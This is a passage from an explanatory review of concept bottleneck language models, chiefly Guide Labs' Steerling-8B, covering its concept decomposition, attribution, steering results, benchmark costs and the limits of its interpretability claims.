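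A model can have low leakage without using its concepts to reach an answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the answer even if they are accurate.

### Adding concepts to a finished language model

In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) added a bottleneck to a small language model used to turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification. The model has six layers, and its activations are 384 numbers long. An algorithm chose 100 Wikipedia categories, favouring those along which the texts varied most. To get a direction for each category, the researchers ran a description of it through the model's first five layers.

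Their concept layer projects each text's activation onto the 100 directions, which gives 100 similarity scores. It uses these scores to rebuild the closest activation that the directions can form, so anything at right angles to all of them is lost. The researchers then retrained the last layer to work with the rebuilt activations.

A classifier using the original model was 90.8% accurate on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and classifiers using the altered versions were 90.4 to 91.1% accurate. Turning down the *Economy* score changed the classification of some reviews that complained about prices from negative to positive.

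The researchers show only a few such reviews. The categories chosen for Yelp also include *Potato museums*, *Antarctica* and *Veto*, which are unlikely to make a review positive or negative. Almost any 100 directions might preserve enough information for this task. The researchers don't report a comparison with random ones, so the accuracy isn't evidence that the named concepts explain the verdicts.

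### How Steerling-8B divides an activation

The company Guide Labs has trained a much larger language model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, with concepts from the start (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it fills in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and repeatedly fills the one it can predict most confidently.

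After the last layer, a concept module splits the activation at each token into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The residual here is whatever the concepts miss, and has nothing to do with the residual stream.

To create the 33,732 known concepts, the researchers had a language model from the company Mistral write about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the Mistral model name the remaining groups, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

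A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the concept's scores at the individual tokens:

passage score = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

Token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a passage score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. Training pushes the passage score towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. The model also learns a direction for each concept. The known part of the activation at each token is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's score at that token.

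The 101,196 unknown concepts have no labels. Training makes their sum approximate what is left of the activation after subtracting the known concepts, and penalises linear overlap between the known and unknown parts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each token.

Because the unembedding is linear, the score of any possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. A known concept contributes

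*k* × (*K* · *W*),

where *k* is the concept's score, *K* is its direction and *W* is the unembedding's row for the token. If *French landmarks* has a score of 0.8 and its direction would add 3 to the score of "Paris" at full strength, it contributes 2.4. The researchers call this *concept attribution*. They can also retrieve training passages that resemble an output, but they stress that the resemblance doesn't show that those passages caused it.

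### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction as

(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a token's score. The average share was 85.1% after the main stage of training, 87.6% after a second stage, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions.

These figures don't separate known from unknown concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts with human names. The formula also counts contributions that cancel each other out. If the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, even though their net contribution is zero and the total of 1 comes from the residual.

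The concepts' share also depends on the model's design. To save memory, the researchers confined all the unknown directions to 256 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. In a smaller model, this lowered the share from about 90% to 80% with no loss of ability.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates the module's role when it says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The three parts always add up to the original activation, so deleting the module from the finished model would leave the output unchanged. The module affects the model mainly through training, in which the researchers randomly left out parts of the residual and often replaced predicted concept scores with the labels. This encouraged the model to put useful information into the concepts, but predictions can still depend on information in the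 residual.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without the residual hurt performance more. A smaller model trained this way scored about 31% on a four-choice test of everyday understanding, compared with 36% for a model with the residual and 25% for guessing. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that other concept bottleneck models also have routes around their concepts, and that closing these can greatly reduce performance.

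### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks before this training and six after it:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
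| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA2 both before and after instruction training. It scored about 10 points lower than LLaDA, another diffusion model, before instruction training and 21 points lower after it. The other models were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power and on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. All of these models are far behind the best models of late 2026.

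The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, which allows a fairer comparison. As computing power increased, prediction errors fell at least as fast with the module as without it. The researchers think the faster fall is partly an artefact, because the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. So the loss of accuracy from the module didn't seem to grow with scale in the range they tested. But they didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so its effect on Steerling-8B's accuracy is unknown.

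### Steering with the model's own directions

In Steerling-8B, the direction for each known concept is one of the model's parameters, so researchers don't have to estimate it from examples as they would for an ordinary model. They can scale it to length 1 and add it to the activations, and they can calculate in advance how much it would change each token's score at the last step.

Suppressing a concept takes more care, because subtracting its direction lowers the scores of words that point the same way but raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. Subtracting a concept for publishing, for example, promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore lower the scores of only the related words.

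Steering was less reliable than the design might suggest. The model uses these directions after its last layer, but steering adds them in earlier layers, which had not been exposed to such changes during training. At first, about a third of the concepts failed to activate, however strongly the researchers steered. The researchers then trained the model to detect an added concept and produce words associated with it.

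For 72 random concepts, a language model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for how well they read. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either of the other two is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
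| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but made the text worse. Even after extra training, steering's combined score only matched the score from prompting the earlier version of the model. Madsen and colleagues don't report how well prompting works on the later version. The later version also had other training, but in a shorter controlled run, the steering exercises alone raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change on ordinary benchmarks.

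Nguyen (2026) steered 100 concepts on 20 prompts each in an earlier test at Guide Labs, described in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its quality score. Neither test checked whether steering left related concepts unchanged, so they don't show how precise the steering is.

### What the names leave out

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could affect their model, for example if a score called *sports* also contained information about gender. The score's effect on the output could still be calculated exactly, but its name would not describe everything it contained. To try to prevent this, they replaced predicted scores with labels during training, but they phased this out in the second stage because the model has no labels in ordinary use.

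None of Guide Labs' four main measures tests directly for leakage. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts, but a score for *sports* can detect that concept very well and still contain information about gender.

The automatic names did fairly well in a small study. People saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

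This study tested names for groups of passages, not the directions the model learned. A Mistral model checked the directions by rating how well each one's name fit the words it promotes, and the average was about 3.8 out of 5. The same Mistral model also wrote the original tags, named the concepts and scored the steering, so its ratings and scores could share the errors in its tags and names. Nearly all the other evidence about Steerling-8B also comes from its developers.

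The unknown concepts have no names, so interpreting them poses the same problem as interpreting sparse autoencoder features. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs identifies them by the words they promote most. Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the concepts before training makes explanations comparable between training runs. This is an advantage over autoencoders, but only for the known concepts, since two runs may discover different unknown ones.

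A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concept scores to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This worry is only partly justified, because at the last step, changing a concept's contribution while keeping everything else fixed changes the output scores by exactly the calculated amount. But the earlier layers may already have determined the answer, and the concept scores may only describe it.

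In the Eiffel Tower sentence, for example, the module might show that *French landmarks* raised the score of "Paris", but it wouldn't show whether an earlier layer had first identified the country. In the sum that Claude Opus 4.5 solved through 21 and 42, a module after the last layer could easily miss both numbers. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their guarantee as covering specific questions about attribution, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

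Adding concept modules at several depths might reveal more of the model's reasoning steps. Bidusa and Markovitch put concept layers at two depths of their small model with almost no loss of accuracy. A larger model would also need a suitable set of concepts. Most of Steerling-8B's known concepts are topics of passages, so even a module in the middle of the model might show *arithmetic* but not that the number being carried forward was 21.
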